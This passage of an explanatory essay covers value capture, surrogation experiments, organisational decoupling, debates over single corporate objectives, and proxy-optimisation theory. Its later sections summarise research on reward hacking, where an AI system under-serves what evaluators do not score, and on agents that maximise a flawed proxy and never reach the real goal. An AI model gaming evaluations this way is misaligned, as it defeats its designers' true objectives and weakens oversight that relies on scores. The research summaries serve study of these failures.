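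Value capture, as Nguyen defines it, occurs when someone has rich or still-developing values, their surroundings (often an institution) present them with a simpler version, and they adopt that version unchanged, so that it comes to dominate their decisions in that area. Nguyen put it more briefly in an interview when *The Score*, a book on the subject, appeared in January 2026: "the simplified version takes over" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, 2026). One of Nguyen's examples there is a person who joins a social media platform to connect with people and becomes obsessed with its numbers.

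A person can use a proxy without value capture if they keep checking it against what they care about. Someone who wants to feel healthier might aim for a daily number of steps, then ask after a few months whether walking more has helped. If it hasn't, they pick another target. A captured person keeps aiming for the same number even when their knees hurt. Capture can also leave a person's stated values unchanged, which Nguyen calls "application capture". For example, an academic may say for a whole career that understanding matters most, yet judge each article by its citations.

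Nguyen uses Porter's history to explain why institutions' measures leave so much out. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was the amount of land that could support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. This made it a good measure of what the land was worth to a household, but only people with local knowledge could apply it. A distant official can use acres without knowing the soil. A measure that works for people who share little background has to mean the same thing to all of them, so it has to omit whatever only some of them would understand.

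Student grades work in a similar way. A teacher's written comments can address originality in one essay and clarity in another, and can suit a future nurse or a future journalist. But an admissions officer can't sort a thousand such comments in a spreadsheet. A grade average is easy to sort because it drops the detail. If Nguyen is right, a better-designed metric would not fully solve this problem, because the features that make a measure useful across a large institution also make it a poor fit for any one person or small group.

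People adopt these measures even when nobody rewards them for it, partly because familiar, easily understood information tends to seem more believable, and numbers are very familiar. A clear score also makes life simpler. Nguyen compares this to the pleasure of playing a game, where players know exactly what they are trying to do and how well they have done it. Colleagues who share a score can also justify their choices to one another without explaining what they find valuable.

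A group can narrow its goals even when it writes its own targets. Nguyen describes, in slightly fictionalised form, a campaign to protect humanities departments at a university. The staff wanted creative new colleagues and a wide range of intellectual interests. But they needed demands that different representatives could track over many years, so they settled on 5% more posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. They left out creativity because nobody could measure it consistently. Nguyen calls this "value swamping" and thinks the loss is acceptable for some large projects, such as vaccination campaigns.

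Nguyen's paper is mainly about why value capture is harmful, and relies on sociologists and historians for evidence that it happens. Much of that evidence comes from places where rank also brought money or jobs. Experiments can better separate the effect of rank from the effect of those rewards.

### What the experiments found

Accounting researchers study a closely related effect called surrogation. For example, a manager trying to make customers happier may come to act as if the score on a customer survey were the customers' happiness. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, proposed that people do this because they replace a hard question, such as "Are customers satisfied?", with an easier one, such as "What is the survey score?"

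In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found stronger surrogation among people whose pay depended on a single measure of a strategy than among people whose pay depended on several. So pay makes the problem worse, but people seem to remember that no one measure is the goal when their pay depends on several imperfect ones. A follow-up, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found that managers surrogated less when they had helped choose the strategy. Discussing the options without choosing did not appear to have the same effect.

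Jeremiah Bentley, another accounting researcher, found evidence in 2019 that rewards can change people's beliefs. People who were paid based on a measure made decisions that favoured it. They then came to believe that the measure had more influence on the real goal, possibly because this made their earlier decisions easier to justify. Letting them explain their decisions in writing reduced both effects. If this happens in workplaces, narrowing that starts with a bonus could continue after the bonus ends.

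In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) tested a simpler possibility, that people give more weight to whatever is shown as a number. In 21 experiments with over 23,000 participants, people typically chose between two options, each better than the other in one respect. The researchers randomized which feature appeared as a number and which appeared in words, symbols or a bar. For example, everyone saw the same two hotels, one with a better rating and one with a lower price. Some saw the price as a figure and the rating as stars, and others saw the rating as a figure and the price as dollar signs.

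| Choice | Option | Chosen when its stronger feature was a number | Chosen when its weaker feature was a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Better rating, higher price | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Summer intern | Better management grade, worse calculus grade | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Conference site | Better connected, less sustainable | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Engineer to promote | Likelier to advance, less likely to stay | 44.2% | 21.8% |
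| Worker to hire, with real pay at stake | Better maths score, worse score on angles | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Charity, in person | Better finance score, worse community score | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| Charity, national US sample | Better finance score, worse community score | 56.0% | 25.9% |

Chang and colleagues call this pattern quantification fixation. Most of the effects they report as Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two percentages, were around 0.25 to 0.4, between the usual benchmarks for small (0.2) and medium (0.5). The effect in the national sample was larger, at 0.62.

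The promotion experiment also included people who saw both features as numbers and people who saw both in words. In these groups, between 28% and 33% chose the engineer who was more likely to advance. The share rose to 44% when only the chance of advancement was a number, and fell to 22% when only the chance of staying was. So mixing the formats caused the distortion, since numbers for both features gave similar results to words for both.

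People seem to favor numbered features partly because numbers are easy to compare. In an experiment about choosing a public park project, researchers presented some scores as awkward fractions, such as 51/68 instead of 75/100. With the simple scores, 84% of people chose the project with the greater community benefit when benefit was given as a number, compared with 75% when efficiency was the number. With the awkward fractions, the preference for the numbered feature disappeared and even reversed slightly, with 73% choosing that project when benefit was the number and 78% when efficiency was. The effect was also stronger among people who felt comfortable with numbers, whether or not they were good at arithmetic.

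Participants' choices shifted but their stated priorities barely changed, which resembles Nguyen's application capture. In a restaurant version, 72% said that cost mattered more than travel time when cost was given as a number, and 76% said so when travel time was. This suggests that a hospital board could sincerely rank fairness above waiting times and still favour waiting times in its decisions if only waiting times are reported as numbers.

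An important limit of the experiments is that the words and bars stood for amounts the researchers could just as well have shown as numbers. A nurse's kindness has no exact numerical equivalent, so the usual remedy of showing both features in the same format may not be possible. The participants also made one-off choices, most of them hypothetical, and many still chose the option that was weaker on the numbered feature.

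### When organisations comply only on paper

Other sociologists have found that official goals and measures often have little effect on daily work, a pattern they call decoupling. John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the best-known explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). An organisation needs outsiders to regard it as legitimate, so it adopts the rules and plans they expect. Some of these would get in the way of the work. Managers therefore keep the paperwork in order, avoid inspecting the work too closely and trust staff to do it sensibly. Meyer and Rowan saw American schools as a good example, because officials checked teachers' qualifications and timetables much more carefully than what happened in lessons.

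The sociologist Angèle Christin found something similar with software. *Algorithms in practice* (2017) compares online newsrooms, where programs showed how many people were reading each article, with American criminal courts, where scores estimated whether a defendant would reoffend. Managers described these tools as important, but journalists and legal professionals often limited the tools' influence by dragging their feet, criticising them openly or gaming them. Some judges and prosecutors largely ignored the scores, and some staff who filled in the forms adjusted the answers to get the score they thought was right.

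Christin's *Counting Clicks* (2018) suggests that this protection depends on how people divide the work. At a New York news site, editors dealt with the traffic figures and writers mostly ignored them. At a Paris site, writers complained about the figures but followed them closely, partly because they saw clicks as a sign that their work mattered to the public.

Because of decoupling, the gap between an organisation's formal policies and its practice, a new metric may not change behaviour. A hospital can report its waiting times every week while its doctors treat patients as they always have. But the same gap can hide narrowing. A hospital can publish a fairness policy and appoint a fairness committee, yet make every decision on cost alone.

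Organizations can't always keep their daily work separate from official policies and outside measures. Law schools could not protect themselves from the rankings in this way, because applicants and employers acted on a school's rank directly. Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) describes an American primary school where teachers had long worked with little interference. When a new principal began to enforce the official accountability policies in classrooms, the teachers lost much of their independence and conflict broke out at the school.

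### What happens if the reward goes but the number stays?

Removing a reward while people can still see the measure helps to separate these accounts. They make different predictions:

| Account | While the reward lasts | After it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Economic, including the multitask problem | People put more effort into what the measure captures | They go back to what they would have done without the reward |
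| Surrogation and value capture | People put more effort into what the measure captures | They go on pursuing the measure |
| Decoupling | Records change more than the work does | Record-keeping slips and the work stays much the same |

In laboratory experiments, Choi and colleagues found that surrogation, or treating a measure as the goal itself, persisted when they removed the incentive, and even when favouring the measure cost people money. *Surrogation*, a later laboratory study, found that people surrogated when they merely had a measure in front of them, with no pay attached. The study also supports the idea that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the goal apart.

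Nguyen cites an example from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry that seems to show the same thing among governments. The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries by quality of life. Its creators attached no reward to the ranking and warned that it was a gross simplification, but governments still worked hard to improve their positions. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because a higher rank can bring a government prestige, and politicians may value that as much as money.

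Some field evidence goes against this expectation. In the Kenyan trial of prizes for teachers, the gain on the prize formula disappeared once the prizes stopped, even though pupils still sat the exams. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (2018), by Minchin, Roland and colleagues, reports a much larger case, in which the health service stopped paying English general practices in 2014 for meeting some of its quality indicators. The researchers followed 12 of these indicators in the records of more than 2,800 practices, and performance on all 12 fell. Recorded lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure dropped by about 62 percentage points within a year. Thyroid tests, whose results usually enter the record automatically, fell by only about 12 points.

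These falls are hard to explain if doctors had adopted the indicators as their own goals. The difference between advice and blood tests also suggests some decoupling, since doctors may have kept giving advice but stopped recording it. However, the practices also had less reason to look at the figures after 2014, so the reward was not the only thing that changed. The doctors also had their own training and ideas about good care to return to. Participants in a surrogation experiment know the company's goals only from what the researchers tell them, so they may rely more readily on the measure.

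## Is an institution sometimes better off with one objective?

Most of the law schools and hospitals that narrowed their goals did so without planning to, under pressure from rankings or targets. Some economists argue that an organisation should narrow its goals on purpose, because people with a single objective make clearer decisions and are easier to hold to account. The debate is mostly about companies, and the objective usually proposed is the firm's market value.

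### Jensen's argument

Jensen (2001) made the best-known case for a single objective in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*. He starts from the logical point that nobody can maximise two things at once unless whatever raises one always raises the other.

| Price | Yearly profit | Market share |
|---|---|---|
| Low | £4m | 30% |
| Medium | £6m | 20% |
| High | £5m | 10% |

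A manager told to maximise both profit and market share has to choose between a low, medium and high price. The medium price does better than the high one on both goals, so the manager can rule out the high price. But the goals don't settle the choice between low and medium, because each does better on one of them. Real firms also want growth, quality and satisfied customers, and every added goal leaves more pairs of options that the goals don't rank. Jensen concluded that purposeful behaviour requires a single number to maximise.

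The logic is sound, but it only shows that the manager needs some way to rank the options. A formula that weights both goals would do, as would a rule such as "earn as much as possible while keeping at least 25% of the market". To show that the number should be market value, Jensen relies on the economic result that society does best when each firm maximises its own market value, provided there are no monopolies and no externalities (costs or benefits that fall on outsiders, such as pollution). Those conditions are demanding, and the result doesn't apply to institutions that have no market value, such as public hospitals.

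Jensen was also concerned about accountability. A manager with several goals can excuse failure on one by pointing to success on another, such as happier staff when profits fall. This makes it hard for the owners to tell a reasonable compromise from poor management.

### Do several objectives protect anyone?

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, dropped its long-standing view that companies exist mainly for their shareholders. Its members promised to "deliver value" to customers, workers, suppliers and communities too. Lawyers and economists call such groups stakeholders.

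Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) argue in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* that corporate promises to serve stakeholders do them more harm than good. A company that treats its workers well only because that is profitable in the long run still has one objective. It has several objectives only if it would sometimes help workers at its shareholders' expense.

Supporters of this more ambitious version rarely settle who counts as a stakeholder. They tend to overlook how often the groups' interests conflict, and generally offer no method for balancing them. They leave all of this to the judgement of directors and executives. How workers fare therefore depends on executives' incentives, and Bebchuk and Tallarita think executives have strong incentives not to help stakeholders beyond the point where it benefits shareholders.

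Their survey of companies that joined the 2019 statement found that most chief executives did not seek their board's approval before or after signing. Most of the companies' governance guidelines still put shareholders first, even though many companies revised theirs in the year after the statement. This suggests the signatories did not expect to change much. It is weaker evidence of insincerity, because a chief executive who believed the company already treated everyone well would also see no need for a board vote.

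Bebchuk and Tallarita expect two kinds of harm. Executives who answer less to shareholders may run their companies less well, which leaves less for everybody. And people who trust companies to protect stakeholders may stop pressing for laws that would do so. Bebchuk and Tallarita want those laws, including labour protections, consumer regulation and carbon taxes. They think other stakeholders' interests matter too, but that governments should protect those interests from outside the company while companies pursue one objective.

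### Shareholders who want more than money

That arrangement needs governments that can pass suitable laws. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, are less optimistic that governments can. For example, it would be very hard to write a regulation requiring companies to treat their workers with dignity.

Hart and Zingales accept that many public companies should serve their shareholders, but deny that this means maximising market value. Shareholders are ordinary people, some of whom pay extra for free-range chicken or an electric car. Someone willing to spend $100 to prevent $120 of pollution may well want a company they part-own to do the same.

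The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should make money and leave individuals to spend it on good causes. Hart and Zingales agree when the cause is charity, since a shareholder can give as easily as a company can. But often the same activity produces both the profit and the harm. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass killings. If shareholders want fewer killings, it may be much cheaper for Walmart to stop selling the magazines than for shareholders to spend their dividends on gun control.

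Their model has a company choosing between a clean technology and a dirty one. A shareholder votes for the clean one if

clean profit > dirty profit − λ × damage

where λ is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the shareholder gives to harm done to other people. Suppose the dirty technology earns 100 and does 30 of damage, and the clean one earns 90 and does none. Anyone with λ above one-third will vote for clean. But the model also assumes that people feel responsible only for choices they take part in, so they will pay full price for shares in a dirty company. The company is worth 100 if it is dirty and 90 if it is clean. A board that maximises market value will therefore choose the dirty technology even if every shareholder would vote against it.

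If the damage were only 10, switching to the clean technology would cost shareholders as much as it saved other people. That would be like the company giving its shareholders' money to charity. Nobody in the model would vote for it, and Friedman's advice would be right.

Hart and Zingales propose letting shareholders vote on such questions. They admit that managers could use vague ethical goals as cover for self-interest, which is close to Bebchuk and Tallarita's objection. A vote takes some of that discretion away from managers, but it protects outsiders only as far as shareholders care about them. The company also still has a single objective, shareholder welfare, though this now includes more than money. Their later article, *The New Corporate Governance*, points out that shareholders now sometimes press companies to do things that may lower the companies' market value, which is hard to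 explain if shareholders want only money.

A public hospital has no shareholders to vote, but its managers still have to choose between options that are better in different ways. This can cause trouble even when everyone means well.

### How several goals can stop an organisation improving

Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, used a simulation to study this problem in isolation. Everyone in their simulated firm wants the same things, so the problem arises because one decision can affect many goals, not because of selfishness or badly designed pay. For instance, a salesperson might have a customer who would be better served by a product due out in six months. Selling the current product helps this year's sales but may disappoint the customer, while waiting may lose the customer to a competitor.

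The simplest version works as follows:

1. The firm faces 24 yes-or-no decisions, and each one affects every goal.
2. For each possible answer, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each goal. This is what the answer contributes to that goal.
3. The firm's score on a goal is the average of its 24 contributions, so it starts at about 0.5.
4. In each round the firm tries changing one decision, chosen at random. It keeps the change only if no goal suffers.
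5. After 250 rounds the program averages the firm's scores across all the goals. Ethiraj and Levinthal ran the whole process 250 times and averaged the results.

The firm finished at about 0.66 with one goal and about 0.58 with two. With eight goals, it barely improved, staying at about 0.5.

Some simple arithmetic explains these results. A random change has a one-in-two chance of helping any given goal. The goals are unrelated, so the chance that it helps all of them halves with each goal added. When a change does pass, it raises that decision's contribution to each goal by one-third on average. With G goals, the expected final score is therefore

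0.5 + 1/3 × (1/2)^G

| Number of goals (G) | Chance that a change helps every goal | Expected final score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 0.50 |

In Ethiraj and Levinthal's model, managers with many goals reject almost every proposal because it would harm something they care about. Jensen had predicted that such managers would suffer "confusion and a lack of purpose", but the managers in the model aren't confused.

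In a more complex version, the effect of one decision depended on other decisions, both within and between four departments. The firm did slightly better with one, two or four goals because these links sometimes moved it out of a mediocre position, but with eight goals it still got stuck.

### Three ways out

Ethiraj and Levinthal then gave the complex firm's managers fewer goals to consider at a time. In one set of simulation runs, the whole firm pursued a single goal. In another, different departments had different goals. In the last, the firm pursued one goal at a time and switched at intervals. Ethiraj and Levinthal still measured the firm's performance as its average across all the goals, including those that managers were ignoring.

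All three methods beat pursuing every goal at once. They did about equally well with four goals, but dividing the goals among departments did best with eight, because each goal was still some department's responsibility.

The same average can come from even or uneven results across the goals. In the simple version with four goals, if the whole firm pursues one goal, it can expect to reach about 0.67 on that goal and 0.5 on each of the other three. If each department takes a different goal, the firm can expect about 0.54 on all four. The average is 0.54 both times. A firm that sees its goals as different routes to profit might not care how the results are spread, but a hospital would care if fair treatment were one of the three goals left at 0.5.

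The best method also depended on how the goals were related. When improving one tended to improve the others, pursuing a single goal worked best. When the goals conflicted, pursuing one damaged the rest, and pursuing them in turn worked better. Dividing the goals among departments worked less well when the departments' decisions strongly affected one another, because each department kept undoing the others' work.

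Richard Cyert and James March described the idea of taking goals in turn before the simulation did, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). The book treats a firm as a coalition of groups that want different things, such as steady production, high sales or large profits. The groups often deal with one goal at a time, let separate departments make some decisions, and use spare resources to keep everyone reasonably content, without resolving their conflicts.

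Komatsu, a Japanese maker of earth-moving equipment, deliberately focused on one objective at a time. According to a case study cited by Ethiraj and Levinthal, its head, Ryoichi Kawai, concentrated on quality in the early 1960s, cost from 1965 to 1970, and then international expansion. The company returned to cost in the late 1970s and turned to widening its product range in the early 1980s.

In the simulation, the firm's overall score dropped sharply when it switched goals, because changes that helped the new goal undid gains on the old one. With eight goals, the firm worked on each for only 32 rounds at a time, which was too short for much progress. A hospital that spends a year on infections and the next on waiting times would need some way to stop infections from rising again.

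### What if the decision-maker can add the goals up?

The simulated firm gets stuck because it can't weigh a gain on one goal against a loss on another. Ethiraj and Levinthal defend this assumption with evidence that people find such comparisons hard. For example, many people keep separate mental budgets for clothes and restaurants, although the money is interchangeable. But they concede that if managers could turn all the effects of a decision into one number, "the problem of multiple goals is trivial".

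In the simple version, a manager who judged each change by its effect on the average of all the goals could expect to score about 0.62 with two goals and 0.56 with eight. The score still falls as goals are added, because the goals conflict, but the firm no longer gets stuck.

A computer can add eight numbers instantly, so this argument for narrow goals does not apply to it. It might not even need to add them, because some options are better on every goal. There are about 16.8 million ways to answer 24 yes-or-no questions, and on average about 65,000 of them would beat the simple firm's starting point on all eight goals. The firm misses them because it changes one decision at a time. Ethiraj and Levinthal also tested letting the complex firm change a quarter of its decisions at once, but only every 25 rounds. That gave it about ten attempts per run, which is far too few when only about one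 random attempt in 256 would improve every goal.

More computing power therefore weakens the case for giving a decision-maker only one goal, but it doesn't determine which of those 65,000 combinations to choose, since some are better for one goal and some for another. Ethiraj and Levinthal treat the limits of human thinking and the incommensurability of goals as the same assumption, but a faster computer can solve only the first problem. If healing and fairness are incommensurable, the computer will combine them using whatever weights somebody gave it.

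The program also has exact information about how each decision affects each goal. But a hospital might have good figures for waiting times and none for training. A computer with only those figures would be very good at finding ways to shorten waits, but it could not detect any harm to training.

### Evidence from real firms

Researchers have rarely tested these arguments on actual companies. Obloj and Sengul (2020) did so in *What do multiple objectives really mean for performance?*, using data on French manufacturers' goals and results. Firms did better on a measure, such as cost or market share, when it was one of their goals, but worse the more other goals they had. This held for most goals, though not all, and for both simple and complex firms.

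Having several goals also had a benefit. When a firm pursued two goals at once, such as efficiency and quality, its results on them moved together more closely. Sengul suggests in *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial* that managers who must pursue both may look harder for changes that help both, such as a better production process. The simulated firm can't do this because it tries changes at random.

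Extra goals did less harm in firms whose staff often coordinated face to face or that tied pay to performance, and more harm in firms that relied on information technology to coordinate.

These findings fit the idea that attention is limited, but firms choose their own goals, so cause and effect are hard to separate. A firm that has already ordered better machines may be more likely to name quality as a goal. Doing worse on each measure also doesn't mean doing worse overall, because a firm that improves a little on five goals might be better off than one that improves a lot on one.

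Cost and market share can both be means to profit. Airlines face a conflict between more basic ends, safety and profit. Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve studied this conflict in *Safe or Profitable?* (2019), using data on changes to airlines' fleets. They argue that firms with conflicting goals give priority to the one they see as more important for survival. If so, a threat to the organisation, such as the loss of passengers after a crash, may get it to attend to an objective it has neglected. Hospitals rarely face a comparable threat over poor teaching.

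### Narrow attention and narrow ends

People who recommend a single objective may mean that staff work better when they concentrate on one thing, or that only one thing matters. The simulation and the French data bear on the first claim. Ethiraj and Levinthal don't make the second, since they judge the firm on all its goals. They want managers to give each part of the firm only some of the goals, which requires someone to keep the full list. *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* similarly holds that organisations often need to serve two contradictory goals at once, even when they reward only one.

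The view that a company should have only one end depends on someone else looking after the others. Friedman relied on individuals to do this, and Bebchuk and Tallarita rely on governments. The view is harder to apply to public institutions, because society has often already chosen them to look after those other ends. Shareholders can give to medical schools if their company stops giving, but it's not clear who else could train doctors if teaching hospitals stopped.

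A hospital could still ask a ward to concentrate on infections for six months while its managers monitor everything else. But staff may come to think that low infection rates are all there is to good care. In laboratory experiments, this surrogation continued after the reward ended, so announcing that the six months are over might not be enough to reverse it.

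## When does maximising a proxy damage what it leaves out?

In Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulation, a firm that pursued only one of its goals helped the others about as much as it harmed them. Neglect is rarely so harmless in real institutions, because their objectives draw on the same staff, time and money. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that when objectives share resources in this way and a person or machine pushes a proxy as high as it will go, everything the proxy omits falls to its lowest possible level. Whether this makes things worse overall depends on further conditions.

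### Why neglected features fall to their minimum

The model describes each state of the world by n features. A feature is anything that makes the world better or worse, such as short waits or good training, scored so that more is better. True value, u, depends on all n features and rises when any of them rises. The proxy, û, depends on only some of them, and the rest are called "unmentioned". Every feature uses resources, and a state is possible only if its features together use no more than is available. Each feature also has a lowest possible level.

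Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if optimisation settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible level. For example, if a hospital's proxy covers only waiting times and the hospital does more than the minimum of training, it can still raise the proxy. Cutting training slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some staff time, which could then be used to shorten waits. The hospital therefore cannot have made waits as short as possible while training is above its minimum.

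This holds even if each cut in training shortens waits only slightly. Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder, who ignored detail to earn a small speed bonus, produced much the same result, but the theorem does not depend on any assumptions about pay.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and value the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The best balance is 5 on each, a total of 20. Suppose the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure, and no score can fall below zero. Maximising the sum of those two gives about 7.1 on each and zero on the others, a total of 14.1. In the paper's own calculations, true value rose at first, levelled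 off and then fell. It eventually dropped below its starting level, whichever features the designers put in the proxy.

### An example with two features

A smaller example comes from the philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Only happiness (x) and beauty (y) matter, and true value is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them as follows:

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each further unit of either feature therefore takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best state has equal amounts of both, about (3.32, 3.32), worth 6.64. Now suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Maximising it pushes y down to 0, which leaves 19 units of resources for x. The result is about (4.25, 0), worth 4.25.

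An optimiser that starts from (3, 3) might take this route:

| State (x, y) | Resources used | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 16 | 3 | 6 |
| (3.58, 3) | 20 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| (4, 2) | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| (4.17, 1) | 20 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| (4.25, 0) | 20 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The first step uses spare resources, so it raises both the proxy and true value. After that, x can rise only if y falls, and each unit of y given up adds less to x than the one before. The last unit adds only 0.08. Proxy failure is the point where raising the proxy further makes the true objectives worse, and on this route it comes as soon as the spare resources run out.

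An optimiser that starts from (2, 2), worth 4, ends in the same place but gains 0.25. It could have gained 2 by stopping at (4, 2).

Neth calculates that maximising the proxy loses about 2.4 compared with the best possible state, so it would be worth giving up anything less than that to find out the true value and maximise it instead. Compared with doing nothing, maximising the proxy loses 1.75 when starting from (3, 3) and loses nothing when starting from (2, 2).

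### When is the final state worse?

Sometimes a feature the proxy leaves out isn't worth the resources it uses. Suppose true value is x + 2y, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, neither x nor y can be negative, and the proxy is y alone. Maximising the proxy gives x = 0 and y = 5, for a true value of 10, which is the highest possible. So the theorem needs a further condition to show that maximising a proxy does harm.

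Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed one that Neth calls Compactness. Take any level of value v, and consider all the states that are affordable and worth at least v. Ignoring the lower limits on features, this set must be compact, which here means closed and bounded:

{s : u(s) ≥ v and c(s) ≤ 0} is compact for every v

Here s is a state and c(s) is its cost, and the available resources are sufficient for s when c(s) is zero or less. Roughly, nobody can keep changing the world in one direction without either running out of resources or falling below v. Under this condition, maximising an incomplete proxy will bring true value below any given level if some feature the proxy omits can fall far enough. In the example with happiness and beauty, x cannot exceed 4.32, however far y falls. If y could fall to −10, the final state would be worth about −5.7.

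Neth objects that Compactness is too weak because it ignores how far features can actually fall. The happiness example satisfies it, yet starting from (2, 2) the proxy does some good, because y stops at zero. Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out any limit on how bad things can get. Suppose we convert x + y into a score between 0 and 1 that ranks every state in the same order. The best state and the proxy's final state don't change, so the proxy still fails. But Compactness no longer holds, because every state within the resource limit now scores at least 0, however low y is.

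Neth suggests two replacements. Below, S is the set of possible states, K the set of unmentioned features, s⁰ the starting state, and bₖ the lowest possible level of feature k.

| Condition | In words | In symbols | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal Balance | Every best possible state has more than the minimum of some unmentioned feature | For every s in S that maximises u, sₖ > bₖ for some k in K | Maximising the proxy misses the best state |
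| Actual Balance | Some unmentioned feature is above its minimum now, and any state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than now | For some k in K, s⁰ₖ > bₖ, and u(s⁰) > u(s) for every s in S with sₖ = bₖ | Maximising the proxy ends up worse than doing nothing |

In the happiness example, the starting state (3, 3) meets both conditions. The starting state (2, 2) meets only Minimal Balance, because it is worth 4 and the best state without any beauty is worth 4.25.

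Actual Balance is useful for institutions with several objectives because it requires little measurement. It needs only a ranking of states from better to worse, which Neth notes can have gaps, whereas Compactness needs a numerical scale of value. A hospital's managers may not know how many minutes of waiting a training session is worth, but they can still judge that cutting all training would make the hospital worse, however short the waits became.

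The harm depends largely on how good the minimum is. If a regulator ensures that even the minimum level of training is good, a hospital could fall to that level without much harm, which is the idea behind floors.

### How soon does the damage come?

The theorem describes only the final state. Because it makes no assumption about how the optimiser gets there, it can't be used to predict how fast the damage will happen or what signs will precede it. An optimiser starting at (3, 3) could cut beauty at the first step or only at the last. Neth accepts that this is a serious limit, and that other events may interrupt the process before it gets far.

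Few institutions push a proxy to its limit, because their staff usually care about some of what it omits. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) built on Holmstrom and Milgrom to model an AI system with similarly mixed motives. The system has a fixed amount of effort and follows both its evaluators' scores and the designer's real objectives. They proved that it will put too little effort into at least some of what the evaluators don't score, no matter how little the scores influence it.

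That doesn't have to cause much harm. Suppose two qualities matter equally, evaluators score only one of them, and each quality rises with the square root of the effort spent on it. An even split of effort would be best.

| Weight on the scores | Effort on the unscored quality | Loss of total quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 23% |
| 1 | 0% | 29% |

Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as AI agents use more tools, because evaluators would have to check how each tool works with every other. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 things to check, and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A team that could check five things per tool would cover at most 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. But many of the unchecked combinations may hardly matter, so falling coverage does not directly measure damage.

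### Proxies that are only correlated with the goal

Neth's main examples use a proxy that contains part of the true goal. Many real proxies are only correlated with the goal, as waiting times are with good emergency care. The theorem can allow for this, since true value doesn't have to rise with the proxy's features, but it can't represent how strong the correlation is.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from the correlation between the measure and the true goal. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is an error. Optimising means keeping only the options with the highest M. If a health ministry copies the hospitals with the best performance scores, then the more selective it is, the larger the share of its chosen hospitals that scored well partly because of errors in their favour.

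How much this matters depends on how often very large errors occur. If errors follow a normal distribution, huge ones are extremely rare, and high scores remain informative for a long time. If errors are usually small but occasionally enormous, as they might be when a few hospitals falsify their records, those errors fill the top of the list. Choosing only the very best scores can then give worse results than choosing less strictly. The limits are roughly as follows:

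| Correlation between measure and goal | Smallest top share worth selecting, with frequent huge errors | The same, with normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | About half | 12% |
| 0.99 | 14% | One in 50 billion |
| 0.99995 | 1% | No practical limit |

So a correlation of 0.99 could be ample or inadequate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) sensibly concludes that designers of AI systems should test a proxy under the pressures it will face in use, without assuming that every proxy eventually does harm.

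These limits assume that the errors are unrelated to the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. When the goal and the error are normally distributed and the goal varies more, the goal keeps improving as the measure rises, even though the correlation between them falls towards zero among the top options. A vanishing correlation therefore does not prove harm. The paper also constructs a case in which large errors tend to occur when the goal is low. In that case, raising the measure drives the goal towards its minimum, and the goal falls faster when huge errors are rarer, so knowing how often huge errors occur is not enough to predict harm either.

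A proxy can also fail without omitting anything, if it treats a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that usually has to wait a long time, then does a preparatory task with a reward of −1, and then reaches a goal with a large reward. Suppose the goal's reward is 100 and each cycle takes 102 steps on average, so the full cycle earns about 0.97 per step. Suppose also that the designer, knowing that preparation is useful, gives it a reward of 5 per step instead of −1. By this proxy, staying in preparation forever earns 5 per step, while the full cycle earns only about 1.03. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore never reaches the goal, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

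### What the remedies require

The simplest remedy in theory is to hold every feature the proxy leaves out at its current level. From (3, 3) in Neth's example, an optimiser that couldn't change beauty would stop at (3.58, 3), worth 6.58, which is nearly the best possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that when the omitted features are held fixed, every gain on a suitable proxy is a true gain. But somebody has to protect those features, which may not be on any list. A hospital could hold the number of follow-up eye appointments constant, but it can't easily do the same for kindness.

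Another remedy is to switch proxies as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the true value gained from spending a little more on it:

sensitivity of feature i = (∂u/∂sᵢ) / (∂c/∂sᵢ)

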